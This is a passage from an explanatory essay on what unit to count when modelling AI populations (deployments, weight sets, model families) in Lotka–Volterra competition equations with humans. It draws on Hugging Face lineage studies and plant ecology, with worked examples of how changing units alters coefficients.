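Microsoft describes an agent as having a unique, lasting identity separate from any human user's. A company setting up an agent first makes a *blueprint*, a template that specifies the agent's permissions and technical requirements, and then creates one or more "agent instances" from it. Microsoft uses "agent instance" to mean a specific deployment of the blueprint, not a single running copy.

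If a hotel chain makes one blueprint for a reception assistant and sets it up separately at 300 hotels, there is one template and 300 deployments. Microsoft's registry also accepts blueprints, so a count of every record could come to 301. The security company Semperis points out that the registry will accept an agent without a linked identity, so some records may lack the feature that is supposed to distinguish individual agents.

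Growth is also hard to measure from these totals. Reworked (2025) reported that Microsoft's figure was over 3 million agents in October 2025, so the new figure suggests a seventeenfold rise in about a year. But the old figure counted agents that customers had built, while the new one counts registrations and includes agents from other companies' platforms, such as Amazon's and Salesforce's. Some of the apparent increase came from existing agents that an administrator had connected to the registry.

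### When the model changes overnight

Suppose the operator of the bookkeeping agent replaces its model. The agent keeps its instructions, client records, logins and $300 budget, but its weights are all different. Arbel and colleagues compare such cases to the Ship of Theseus, whose sailors replace its planks one by one until none of the originals is left. They intend an A-corp to survive the replacement of all its AIs, as an ordinary corporation survives the replacement of all its staff.

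In a model of competition between bookkeepers, this is still one deployment, because the same budget pays for the same work, so N2 doesn't change. But if the new AI model costs half as much to run, the $300 pays for twice as much work, and the agent may take more business from human bookkeepers. That would raise α12, the effect of one AI unit on the human population, which is constant in the Lotka–Volterra equations. The modeller should keep the agent in the count and estimate α12 again.

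If the operator also erased the client records and rewrote the instructions so that the agent sold shoes, someone modelling bookkeeping agents should record the deployment's death, even though the login stayed the same. Under thick identity, a different change could count as the death, since a new model might pursue different goals while doing the same job.

### One service with a million users

A company offers a personal assistant to a million people. If every user gets the same instructions and tools, and the service keeps nothing between conversations, the assistant is one deployment with many instances. But most such assistants keep some information between conversations. If each user's assistant has its own memory, that user's instructions, and access to that user's calendar and bank account, it has nearly everything that defines a deployment.

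Each user's assistant has a budget, and so does the service as a whole. Cancelling a $20 subscription ends one of the company's million assistants, whereas bankruptcy ends them all. To study whether AI will replace human secretaries, the modeller should count users' assistants. A count of services would stay at one while the company grew from one customer to a million, just as a count of genets would stay at one while Hydrilla filled a lake.

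To model which of five companies will dominate the market, it works better to count users' assistants than services, and to give each company its own equation. Counting services gives a population of five, which is too small for equations that treat N as continuous. The count of assistants should leave out those of people who signed up once and never came back, since including them would inflate it, as happened with Moltbook's count.

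## Weight sets and model families

When an operator replaces the model behind a bookkeeping agent, the deployment continues with a different weight set. The old weight set may still be running elsewhere, or it may exist only as a stored file. Anyone who counts weight sets has to decide when two are the same, and whether to include one that nobody runs in N.

### Files, contents and dormant models

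Copying a file doesn't create a new weight set, so a modeller needs a way to recognise copies. One way is to compare the files' *hashes*, short strings of characters calculated from their contents. If two files differ by even one byte, their hashes will almost certainly differ too. But developers save weights in several formats, so files with different hashes can still hold the same weights. A careful modeller therefore compares the weights inside the files.

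A weight set appears when training produces it and disappears when someone deletes the last copy. The moment it appears is hard to define because training changes the weights in many small steps, and each step gives a new set of numbers. Developers save a few of these sets as checkpoints. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, treat every model as a snapshot from a longer training path. A run of 100,000 steps with ten saved checkpoints could count as 100,000 weight sets, ten, or one if the developer publishes only the last. In practice, a modeller can count only the weight sets that somebody kept.

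Most of those get little use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing AI models, from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one per user per day. Of 1.88 million models, the 851,000 with at least 200 downloads accounted for 97.6 percent of the total, and just 2,875 accounted for about half.

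A stored weight set that nobody is running resembles a dormant seed. It uses almost no electricity and can stay on a disk for years until someone loads it. An ecologist modelling competition for light would count seeds in the soil separately from growing plants, because seeds don't shade anything. A modeller can likewise count a weight set as active while at least one copy is loaded, and count the rest separately as dormant. A weight set becomes dormant when an operator unloads its last copy, and active again if someone reloads it.

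Download figures are a poor guide to which weight sets are active. Longpre and colleagues note that the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running models, keep downloading OPT-125M, a small model that few people use. Downloads can also understate use. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that a company can download a model once and run it on its own machines, so a very large deployment may add only one download.

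### When is a changed model still the same one?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can alter them. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) sort the alterations they found on Hugging Face into four types.

*Quantization* compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. Using half a byte per weight instead of two shrinks model A from 140 gigabytes to about 35, but it rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, which slightly changes nearly every weight. The compressed model's replies will often be close to the original's. But when two possible next words are almost equally likely, a small shift can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

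An *adapter* leaves model A's weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. A common type, LoRA, adds the product of two thin tables to a large table of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million weights, while thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 together hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. The adapter does nothing without its base model. An operator can store it in a separate small file, or add the product to the base weights and save a new full-sized model. Both versions do the same computation, apart from rounding, but a count of full-sized files would include only the second.

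*Fine-tuning* trains a model a little further on new data, such as legal documents, and may change every weight slightly. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models without further training. The simplest merge of two models averages each pair of matching weights.

Whether an altered model still counts as the original depends on the rule used. Under an exact-match rule, two models are the same only if all their weights are identical. Under a same-behaviour rule, they are the same if their outputs on the same test inputs differ by less than a chosen amount.

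| What someone does to model A | Exact-match count | Same-behaviour count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the file | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Compresses it | Rises by one | Often unchanged, unless the tests are strict |
| Adds an adapter | Rises by one, if base and adapter together count as a weight set | Rises if the adapter changes the test answers |
| Fine-tunes it lightly | Rises by one | Rises if the training changes the test answers |
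| Merges it with model B | Rises by one | Usually rises, unless the result behaves much like A or B |

The exact-match rule is clear, but it can count weight sets as different even when they compute the same thing. Horwitz and colleagues note that reordering the neurons in a layer changes the list of weights but not what the network computes, provided that each neuron keeps its own connections. Ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, so a short script could turn one model into millions of weight sets that all give identical answers.

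The same-behaviour rule ignores such changes, but its results depend on the tests. A model fine-tuned on legal documents might match model A on arithmetic questions but differ on questions about contracts. More tests reduce the risk of missing a difference, but every test has to be run on every model.

Any rule that allows small differences also has a logical problem. Suppose model A scores 80 on a test, a compressed copy scores 79, and a fine-tuned version of that copy scores 78. If the rule allows a difference of one point, the first two are the same model and so are the last two, but the first and last are different. To get a definite count, the modeller needs a further convention, such as comparing every version with the original.

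As a compromise, Lambert and Brand include fine-tuned models and adapters when they count new models built on popular language models, but leave out copies that people have repackaged to run on their own computers. Most population models could use a similar rule, counting weight sets by exact match but treating a compressed copy as the same weight set as the original.

The choice of rule has a large effect on the totals. On 3 February 2026, Hugging Face listed 2,556,240 models. Wei and colleagues could place 685,139 of them in a network of parents and offspring:

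| Type | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Base models | 61,386 |
| Fine-tuned models | 243,502 |
| Adapters | 270,177 |
| Quantized models | 124,908 |
| Merged models | 14,455 |

The types add up to slightly more than the total, so some models must belong to more than one type. If a modeller treated every adapter and quantized model as a version of its base model, the count could fall by as much as 395,000, or more than half.

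Jones and colleagues argue that much of the literature on language models presupposes some way of counting them but has no framework for doing so. For example, a researcher might report that Llama 3 70B fails at a certain kind of puzzle. The claim could be about the published weights, a compressed copy, or a service that runs the model with its own instructions, and it may be true of one and false of another. Jones and colleagues propose four levels of analysis, which draw on software and on social epistemology, the study of how groups acquire knowledge. They expect the choice of level to matter for research on language models and for AI ethics.

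### Tracing a model's ancestors

Many of these altered models are closely related, and a model family groups them by descent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives a simple formal definition, in which a family is a tree. The root is a model that a developer trained from scratch, and the other members are all the models that descend from it. Each of these has exactly one parent, the model from which its own training started.

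Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found many family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members over five generations. The base model had 18 children, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of these, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Some other families spanned nearly 40 generations.

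Researchers can build these trees from what developers declare. A Hugging Face page may have a tag that names the base model. Wei and colleagues looked for this tag first, then searched other fields on the page. This method is limited by missing information. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30 percent of models named a parent.

The weights can fill some of the gaps. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly and keeps the neurons in the same order, so a model's closest match in weights is often its parent, child or sibling. Horwitz and colleagues also use upload times, which help to show which model came first, and the recognisable patterns left by duplicates, compressed copies and series of checkpoints. Their initial map, built from declared parents, covered about 63,000 models in 28 connected groups.

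When a model's weights are secret, researchers have to rely on its outputs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to a single token. Among 163 models with at least one known relative in the sample, the most similar model belonged to the same family 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance. The comparison provides useful evidence about ancestry, but assigning each model to the family of its closest match would put about two in five in the wrong family.

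The newsletter Complexity Thoughts notes that models with a common ancestor may diverge after training, while unrelated models may acquire similar abilities. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) studied 18 image generators, five of them merges. It compared the number of steps between each pair of models on the family tree with the difference between their outputs. The correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean that the pairs ranked in the same order on both measures.

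Within one family, a model's close relatives can be quite useful for predicting its performance. Horwitz and colleagues studied 17,500 models descended from Mistral-7B, of which only 300 had scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. When they predicted a model's score from its nearest relative, the average error was 3.2 points, compared with 8.5 for a method that ignored how the models were related.

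Laufer and colleagues measured how closely members of a model family resemble each other. They treated the descriptive data on each model's page, such as its licence, languages and tasks, as its DNA, and compared the terms used. Relatives were more alike than random pairs, but siblings were more alike than parent and child, which is surprising if each child copies its parent with random errors. The researchers conclude that the changes tend to go in the same direction. For example, fine-tuned models often list fewer languages than their parents and usually keep English.

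This is good evidence about how developers adapt and describe models, but it doesn't show that the models' behaviour drifts in the same way. A licence isn't part of the weights, so a developer can change it without training. Developers' software may also make siblings look alike, since about 30 percent of derived models had pages with text marked as automatically generated.

The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, like those of logistic growth, but the level at which a family's curve flattens may not be a carrying capacity. Laufer and colleagues drew the curves from the upload dates of models that were still on the site, so the curves could never fall. They may have levelled off because developers had moved on to a newer base model. The older family could still have had as many users as before, or almost none.

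All these figures cover only models that developers have chosen to share. The weights of the main commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on Hugging Face, so a count of its files is a poor measure of how much of the world's AI use depends on each weight set.

### Where one family ends

A family tree shows which models are related, but the modeller has to choose where to divide it into families. Laufer and colleagues start a new family at every model without a listed parent. They therefore put Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, two sizes of one release from the Chinese company Alibaba, in separate families. Lambert and Brand group all of Alibaba's Qwen models together, including 66 in the Qwen3 series. A modeller could also treat a popular fine-tuned model and its descendants as a new family.

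Behaviour doesn't provide an obvious boundary between families either. *One Token Is Enough* arranged its models in a tree by the similarity of their outputs and cut the tree into 19 groups. The groups scored 0.023 for agreement with the documented families, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. One reason for the low score is that the documented labels included a catch-all category of 17 models from unrelated developers. But the result also shows that a model can be close to its nearest relative even when its family doesn't form a compact group.

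Another possibility is to start a new family where developers begin to build on a derived model instead of its parent. Wei and colleagues measure this with an index:

MDI = (X − Z)/(X + Y + Z)

For the 90 days after a model's release, X is the number of new models derived from it but not from its parent, Z is the number derived from the parent but not from it, and Y is the number derived from both. If X is 3, Y is 1 and Z is 2, the index is 1/6, or about 0.17, so development has shifted slightly towards the new model. Wei and colleagues calculated the index for 29,286 models that had both a parent and descendants. The average was −0.53, and the most common values were close to −1, so most of these models did not draw development away from their parents. A modeller could use the index to find the exceptions, but would still have to choose the value at which a branch becomes a family, because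 the index runs continuously from −1 to 1.

### Merges and training on another model's outputs

A merged model has two or more parents, which turns the tree into a network. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction and fine-tuning to asexual reproduction. They predict that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on Hugging Face might form one connected group.

By February 2026 this had partly happened. Wei and colleagues found 29,362 separate groups, but the largest contained 299,490 models, or 43.7 percent of the network. If this group were a tree, in which every model except the root has one parent, it would have 299,489 links between parents and children. It had 324,020, so at least 24,531 of the links gave a model an additional parent. The group includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, which Google, OpenAI and Alibaba trained separately. If a family is all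 the models connected by links of descent, these three belong to the same family.

Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, which Wei and colleagues classify as a merge, is one of the models that create such connections. Its parents include an image-reading model from Google and a language model from Alibaba. Under the connected-group rule, the first model with parents in two unrelated families would reduce the number of families by one, even though no model had disappeared. A modeller can avoid this by dividing a merged model between its parents' families. A merge that takes 70 percent of its weights from model A and 30 percent from model B would add 0.7 to A's family and 0.3 to B's.

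Finding the proportions isn't always possible. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that tries to reconstruct a model from candidate parents and scores how much a second parent improves the match. An exact merge scores close to 1, but a merge fine-tuned afterwards scores about 0.4. A fine-tuned sibling of one candidate, which isn't a merge, scores about 0.25, because adding an irrelevant parent nearly always improves the fit a little. The tool reports a merge only at 0.30 or above, a threshold close to the scores of both the sibling and the fine-tuned merge.

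Training on another model's outputs, or *distillation*, is harder still to trace. The new model learns to imitate the other's replies and need not contain any of its weights. The two models can also differ in size and layer arrangement, so comparing their weights may not reveal the relationship. Horwitz and colleagues describe tracing these relationships as a largely unexplored problem.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a well-known example of a model that is hard to assign to one family. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on text written by DeepSeek's own model, R1. Its weights therefore descend from Qwen, but much of its new behaviour comes from R1. Lambert and Brand list 24.7 million downloads for it, so its classification matters. Its name doesn't settle the question because it includes both R1 and Qwen. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary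 dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) identifies families by name, which is practical for 1.86 million models but arbitrary in cases like this.

If any amount of learning from another model's outputs counts as descent, all model families could merge into one. Language models now write some of the text on the web, and developers train new models on web text, so a new model may have learned a little from many older ones. A usable definition has to set a minimum, for example by counting distillation as descent only when a developer deliberately trained on a particular model's outputs.

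### The effective number of families

Once a modeller has drawn the boundaries, the plain number of families can still be misleading. There might be three, with one of them accounting for almost all use. The *effective number* allows for this:

effective number = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one family's share of the total. If three families have shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent, the sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and the effective number is 1/0.54, or about 1.9. The population is about as concentrated as one with two families of equal size. Three equal shares would give 3, and a single family would give 1.

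Economists call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and Longpre and colleagues use it to measure concentration among developers and countries. Its reciprocal, the effective number of families, is easier to interpret in a population model because it is measured in families. It is also a rough guide to how much of the population a fault in one family could affect.

The figures in *The ATOM Report* give quite different effective numbers for open language models, depending on what the shares measure. The table gives ranges because the report's figures don't break down part of the total by family. The low end assumes the remainder is as concentrated as possible without any family overtaking the second largest, and the high end assumes it is spread very thinly.

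| What the shares measure | Two largest shares | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New models derived from each family, February 2026 | Qwen 69%, Llama 11% | About 2 |
| Total downloads to March 2026 | Qwen 46%, Llama 23% | 3.0 to 3.7 |
| Tokens served through OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek 31%, Xiaomi 27% | 3.8 to 5.9 |

OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many models. Its figures are the closest of the three to a count of running instances, because a model produces tokens only when somebody is using it. But they cover only the ten most used open models each month, and OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. Download counts are skewed towards small models, which are cheap to run and often used in automated tests.

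A model family's share depends heavily on what is measured. Meta's Llama had the second-largest share of downloads, and developers were still adapting it in February 2026, but its share of OpenRouter's tokens had fallen from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August 2025.

The shares also depend on who gets credit for downloads of an altered model. Longpre and colleagues credit lmstudio-community, an account that mainly shares converted copies of other developers' models, with 16.4 percent of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. This was the largest share, and Qwen's own account had 4.6 percent. They sometimes credit such downloads to the developer of the base model instead, and consider both methods valid. Crediting the base model makes more sense for a count of families, because converting a file doesn't start a new line of descent.

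The effective number also depends on where the modeller divides the tree into families. If the family with 70 percent in the first example were split into two branches of 35 percent each, the effective number would rise from 1.9 to 3.4, even though people would be using the same models.

### The case for each unit

The best argument for counting weight sets is that weights are what AI systems inherit. A new instance starts with the same weights as every other instance of its model, and a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights. Instructions and memory also affect behaviour, but an operator can erase them without changing the weights. Finding out whether AI systems are becoming more truthful, for example, requires knowing which weight sets are spreading. The Mistral results suggest that a weight set's ancestry gives useful information about its traits.

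The number of weight sets is a much worse measure of how much AI there is. Hugging Face gained roughly 700,000 models between the summer of 2025 and February 2026, and most of them probably attracted few users. The count also doesn't reflect how many instances are running. A modeller can keep both numbers by listing the active weight sets and recording how many instances of each are running, as with the genets and shoots of a clonal plant.

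Families are useful in population models because they can last longer than any of their members. In January 2024, developers based 1 percent of their new derived models on Qwen. By February 2026 the figure was 69 percent, and Alibaba had released Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 in the meantime. Llama's share fell from a peak of 44 percent to 11 percent over part of the same period. A population model that treated each weight set as a separate population would show a series of short-lived competitors and could easily obscure Qwen's displacement of Llama.

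However, Qwen's continuity comes from more than its weights. A company can use the same staff and much of the same data to train a new release from scratch, then give it the old name. If families are defined strictly by descent, that release would start a new one, unless the company had also trained it on an older model's outputs. Grouping instances by developer avoids this problem, since the successive releases certainly share a developer.

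## How a change of unit changes the numbers and the coefficients

A modeller who has estimated the competition equations for people and running instances can convert them to deployments or weight sets with a few lines of algebra and no new data, if every larger unit contains the same number of instances. The forecast stays the same, although some of the numbers in it may change by a factor of a billion.

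### Converting instances into larger units

If there are M larger units and each contains k instances, the total number of instances is N2 = kM. For example, three deployments of 100 instances each make 300 instances.

In the equation for people, AI appears only in the term α12 N2, which becomes α12 kM. The competition coefficient for one larger unit is therefore kα12. A deployment running 100 instances uses as much electricity as the 100 instances do, so its coefficient should be 100 times that of one instance.

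The equation for AI takes one more step. Replacing N2 with kM throughout gives:

k dM/dt = r2 kM (1 − (kM + α21 N1)/K2)

Dividing both sides by k, and then dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by k, gives:

dM/dt = r2 M (1 − (M + (α21/k) N1)/(K2/k))

This is the original equation with a carrying capacity of K2/k and a competition coefficient of α21/k. The growth rate r2 does not change. If the number of instances doubles in a year and each deployment still runs 100 instances, the number of deployments doubles too.

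The conversion can't change the winner either. AI can invade if α21 K1 < K2, and the conversion divides both sides of that inequality by k. People can return if α12 K2 < K1, and neither side of that inequality changes, because the conversion multiplies α12 by k and divides K2 by k. The product α12 α21 also stays the same, because the conversion multiplies α12 by k and divides α21 by k.

### One contest in four units

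The table shows an invented case in which the shared resources would support 10 billion people (K1) or 30 billion instances (K2). One instance slows human growth half as much as one person does, and one person slows AI growth a fifth as much as one instance does.

| Instances per unit (k) | K2 | α12 | α21 | Can AI invade? | Can humans return? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 billion | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes (2 billion < 30 billion) | No (15 billion > 10 billion) |
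| 100 | 300 million | 50 | 0.002 | Yes (20 million < 300 million) | No (15 billion > 10 billion) |
| 1 million | 30,000 | 500,000 | 0.0000002 | Yes (2,000 < 30,000) | No (15 billion > 10 billion) |
| 1 billion | 30 | 500 million | 0.0000000002 | Yes (2 < 30) | No (15 billion > 10 billion) |

AI replaces people in every row, and it does so at the same speed. While AI is still rare and people fill the available space, the AI population grows at r2 × (1 − 2/30), or 93 percent of r2, whichever unit the modeller uses. (With only 30 units, chance would matter too, which these equations ignore.)

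α12 runs from 0.5 to 500 million, even though every row describes the same competition. A reader who saw only the top row might think that an AI system is a weaker competitor than a person, while one who saw only the bottom row might think it is overwhelmingly stronger.

People can even fare better with a coefficient of 500 million than with one of 0.5. Suppose the resources would support only 10 weight sets of a billion instances each, and the other values in the bottom row stay the same. Then α12 K2 is 5 billion, which is less than K1, so people can return. AI can still invade, because α21 K1 is 2, which is less than the K2 of 10. The two populations settle at about 5.6 billion people and 8.9 weight sets. We therefore can't judge how strong AI is from α12 without knowing its unit, and even then K2 matters.

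The worst mistake is to mix units. Suppose a modeller takes α12 = 0.5 and α21 = 0.2 from a study of instances and combines them with K2 = 30 from a count of weight sets. Then α21 K1 is 2 billion, far above 30, so AI apparently cannot invade. α12 K2 is 15, far below the K1 of 10 billion, so humans apparently can return. Although each number is correct in its own unit, mixing them changes the forecast from AI replacing humans to AI dying out.

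Ecologists often make this kind of mistake easier by omitting units. In *The Dimensions and Units of the Population Interaction Coefficients*, Arditi, Tyutyunov and colleagues (2021) point to a 2010 study that reported interaction strengths between 0 and 0.05 without a unit. Readers had to work out from the methods section that the unit was square metres per milligram per day. If the study had used grams instead of milligrams, the upper value would have been 50 instead of 0.05.

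Some of the confusion arises because ecologists define interaction strength in at least four ways, each with different dimensions. The α in the equations here has the dimensions of one population divided by those of the other. With units included, the top row has an α12 of 0.5 people per instance and an α21 of 0.2 instances per person.

### Measures that don't depend on the unit

One way to avoid the problem is to measure each population as a fraction of its own carrying capacity. Arditi and colleagues call this fraction the relative yield. The competition coefficients then become:

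β12 = α12 K2/K1 and β21 = α21 K1/K2

β12 compares the effect of a full AI population on human growth with the effect of a full human population. In the invented contest it is 1.5, and β21 is about 0.07, in every row of the table. AI can invade because β21 is below 1, and people can't return because β12 is above 1. These coefficients are pure numbers, so two modellers who count different AI units can compare them directly.

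The drawback is that the modeller has to know both carrying capacities, and Arditi and colleagues call carrying capacity a problematic notion. It is especially hard to estimate for AI because the number of AIs has not yet settled at any limit. The growth rates must also be positive, since a carrying capacity makes no sense otherwise.

Another pair of unit-free numbers comes from the theory of coexistence. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, set out the version for two species. *Niche overlap* measures how strongly the populations compete with each other compared with how strongly each competes with itself. The *fitness ratio* measures which of them has the advantage. In the notation used here:

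niche overlap = √(α12 α21)

fitness ratio = (K1/K2) × √(α21/α12)

The populations coexist if the fitness ratio lies between the niche overlap and 1 divided by the niche overlap. For the contest in the table, the overlap is 0.32, so coexistence requires a fitness ratio between 0.32 and 3.2. The ratio is 0.21, so people lose. Changing the AI unit affects neither the overlap nor the fitness ratio, since the factors of k cancel.

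Song and colleagues derived overlap and fitness from models of what the species consume, and found that changing one nearly always changed the other, in a direction that depended on the details. They warn against treating the two numbers as separately adjustable, and recommend treating them as summaries of competition rather than as its causes. A policy such as moving data centres to places where few people live would therefore probably change both.

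The size of the area can also distort coefficients. Arditi and colleagues simulated individuals that each reduced their neighbours' reproduction, in one habitat and in another twice as large. They measured how much each additional individual lowered the growth rate. The effect was smaller in the larger habitat because the individuals were further apart, even though they behaved identically in both. When the researchers used individuals per unit area instead of total numbers, the effect was the same in both habitats.

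α escapes this problem because it is a ratio of two such effects, so the area cancels. It cancels only if the modeller counts both populations over the same area, however. A model that combined one country's people with the whole world's instances would lose this protection.

Carrying capacity doesn't reliably indicate competitive ability, even when every population is counted in the same unit. Herben and Suzuki (2002), in *A simulation study of the effects of architectural constraints and resource translocation*, simulated clonal grasses. They grew each species alone to see how many shoots it settled at, then with a second species that differed in only one trait. When all shoots were the same size, longer gaps between shoots, wider branching angles or more frequent branching made a species a better competitor without changing how many shoots it had when grown alone. By the same logic, a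 forecast that the world's chips could hold 30 billion instances doesn't show how those instances would fare in competition with people.

### When the number of instances per unit changes

The conversion assumed that k stays constant, which it rarely does. When it changes, the three growth rates are related as follows:

growth rate of larger units = growth rate of instances − growth rate of k

This follows from N2 = kM, since the proportional growth of a product is the sum of the proportional growth of its parts.

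Suppose a developer releases one weight set and scales it from 1,000 running copies to 1 million in a year. The number of instances grows at an average rate of 6.9 a year, which is the natural logarithm of 1,000. The number of instances per weight set, k, grows at the same rate, so the number of weight sets does not grow. Both counts are correct, but the AI population increases a thousandfold when measured in instances and stays the same when measured in weight sets.

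The two counts can also move in opposite directions. Suppose there are 1,000 weight sets with 1,000 running instances each. A year later, the less popular weight sets are no longer in use, and the remaining 750 have 2,000 instances each. The number of weight sets has fallen by a quarter, while the number of instances has risen by half, from 1 million to 1.5 million.

Fixed coefficients fail in such cases because their values depend on k. If the modeller in the invented contest estimated the equations for weight sets when k was 1,000, α12 was 500 people per weight set and K2 was 30 million weight sets. If k has since risen to 1 million, α12 should now be 500,000 and K2 should be 30,000.

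Suppose there are 1,000 weight sets, or a billion instances. With the old coefficient, they slow human growth only as much as 500,000 extra people would, or 0.005 percent of the human carrying capacity. The correct figure is 500 million people, or 5 percent. The old values may still predict the right winner, because the errors in α12 and K2 cancel and their product is still 15 billion. But the modeller will badly underestimate how far the replacement has gone. Updating only one of the two values would be worse, because it would mix old and new units.

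The modeller could instead give k its own equation. If the number of weight sets is constant, all the growth takes place in k:

dk/dt = r2 k (1 − (kM + α21 N1)/K2)

Here crowding depends on kM, the total number of instances, so this equation is the instance equation divided by M. If the number of weight sets also changes, the model needs another equation for M. The resulting model resembles Harper's two-level count of clonal plants.

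When a deployment has no instances running, k is zero and K2/k is undefined. Averaging k over a week or a month avoids this, as long as the daily pattern stays much the same.

### Units of very unequal size

A single value of k also causes problems if the units differ greatly in size, even when none of them is growing. Suppose there are 100 weight sets, one with 1 million instances and 99 with 1,000 each. That makes 1,099,000 instances in all, an average of 10,990 per weight set. Using that average for k gives the correct total effect on people today.

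A model that counts weight sets gives the wrong answer as soon as the mix of large and small sets changes. If ten more small weight sets appear, the count rises by 10 percent and the equations raise the pressure on people by 10 percent, but the number of instances rises by only 0.9 percent. If the largest weight set closes, the count falls by 1 percent, but 91 percent of the instances disappear.

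Plant ecologists have the same difficulty with neighbours, because a count ignores their size. Ramseier and Weiner (2006) point out in *Competitive effect is a linear function of neighbour biomass* that ten seedlings within two metres of a tree barely slow its growth, while ten large trees at that distance slow it a great deal.

Ramseier and Weiner tested the effect of size with *Kochia scoparia*, a plant whose weight they could estimate accurately without cutting it. They planted a target in the middle of each of 36 pots. In most pots they surrounded it with six neighbours, all 5 centimetres away. They sowed the neighbours at different times to produce five size classes, and grew a sixth group of targets without neighbours. They measured every plant once a week.

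Over the last two weeks, the targets' growth rates fell linearly as the neighbours' weight increased. Neighbour weight accounted for 75 percent of the variation in target growth in one week and 86 percent in the next. Counting neighbours could not have distinguished the five size classes, since every target in them had exactly six. A gram of neighbour had the same effect whether the neighbour was larger or smaller than the target.

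This is good evidence for weighing competitors instead of counting them, though it comes from one species in pots with limited soil. Ramseier and Weiner note that in an experiment with thale cress, a neighbour's effect was proportional to the logarithm of its size. In that case, a neighbour ten times as large would have less than ten times the effect.

The choice of measure can also change which competitor looks strongest. Howard (2001), in *The Relationship of Total and Per-Gram Rankings in Competitive Effect*, compared five grassland plants in an old field in Michigan. Howard cleared the other species from 150 plots, each dominated by one of the five, and transplanted target plants into them. The neighbours were thinned to a range of densities, and everything was harvested and weighed at the end of the growing season.

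The grass *Poa compressa* ranked fourth of the five species in total effect, meaning how much a dense stand reduced the targets' growth, but first in effect per gram. It was also the most common of the five in the field. Across all five species, the rank correlation with natural abundance was 0.80 for the per-gram effect and 0.30 for the total effect. With so few species, even 0.80 could be a coincidence. Howard suggests that a high effect per gram may help a plant throughout its life, while a large total effect helps only once the plant has outgrown its neighbours.

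The same reversal can happen with AI companies. Suppose one instance from company A slows human growth as much as 0.5 people would, and one from company B as much as 0.1 people. A runs 1,000 instances per deployment and B runs 100,000. Per instance, A's competitive effect is five times B's. Per deployment, A's coefficient is 500 and B's is 10,000, so B's effect is 20 times A's.

### Where the limit acts

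When two counts give different growth rates, the modeller needs a reason to prefer one. One option Clarke considers is to record both, wait many years and see which gave the better prediction. This would be slow, and it wouldn't show whether the same count would work for another species, or even for the same population later.

*Hierarchical Selection and Fitness in Modular and Clonal Organisms* (Pedersen and Tuomi, 1995) is a better guide. Pedersen and Tuomi worked through three examples of selection in organisms built from repeated parts. In the two examples without crowding, the growth rate was the same at every level, whether they counted small parts or whole clones. In the example with crowding, the growth rate differed between levels. They concluded that which level to use depends on how crowding operates, and that there is no fundamental level that a biologist should choose in advance.

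A clonal population that grows without crowding will usually settle into a steady mix of small and large genets. The average number of shoots per genet then stops changing, so genets and shoots increase at the same rate. Crowding can make the two rates differ. Suppose a meadow has room for only 1,000 shoots and begins with 50 genets of 20 shoots each. Seedlings cannot establish in the shade, half the genets die, and the 25 survivors spread into the gaps until they have 40 shoots each, which brings the total back to 1,000 shoots.

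In this meadow, shade limits the number of shoots, so a plant succeeds by occupying more of the 1,000 places. Counting genets would give a plant with 40 shoots the same weight as a plant with one. Genets would be the right unit for the crowding term if the population were limited instead by bare patches where seedlings could take root, and each genet needed one patch however large it grew.

AI instances compete for limited computing power much as plants compete for light. Suppose company A runs one weight set with 1 million instances, and company B runs ten weight sets with 100,000 instances each. If the instances are alike, both companies use the same amount of computing power. If A fine-tunes its model and moves half its instances to the new version, it has two weight sets but leaves as much computing power for others as before. The crowding term therefore belongs in an equation that counts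 instances.

Other limits apply to the number of models. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had to retire old models to make room for new ones, because the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available "scales roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". This makes sense because even a model with few users needs its own loaded copy, and their requests cannot be batched with requests to another model.

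Suppose a developer can afford to serve ten models. Ignoring competitors, the number of models it serves might follow this equation:

dM/dt = r M (1 − M/10)

The developer's budget for maintaining separate models limits it to ten models, regardless of the number of instances. If its computing power doubles and that budget stays the same, it will still serve ten models, each with twice as many instances. A modeller who calculated the carrying capacity for models by dividing K2, the limit on instances, by k, the number of instances per model, would expect 20. The algebra is correct, but it converts a limit on instances into a limit on models that doesn't exist.

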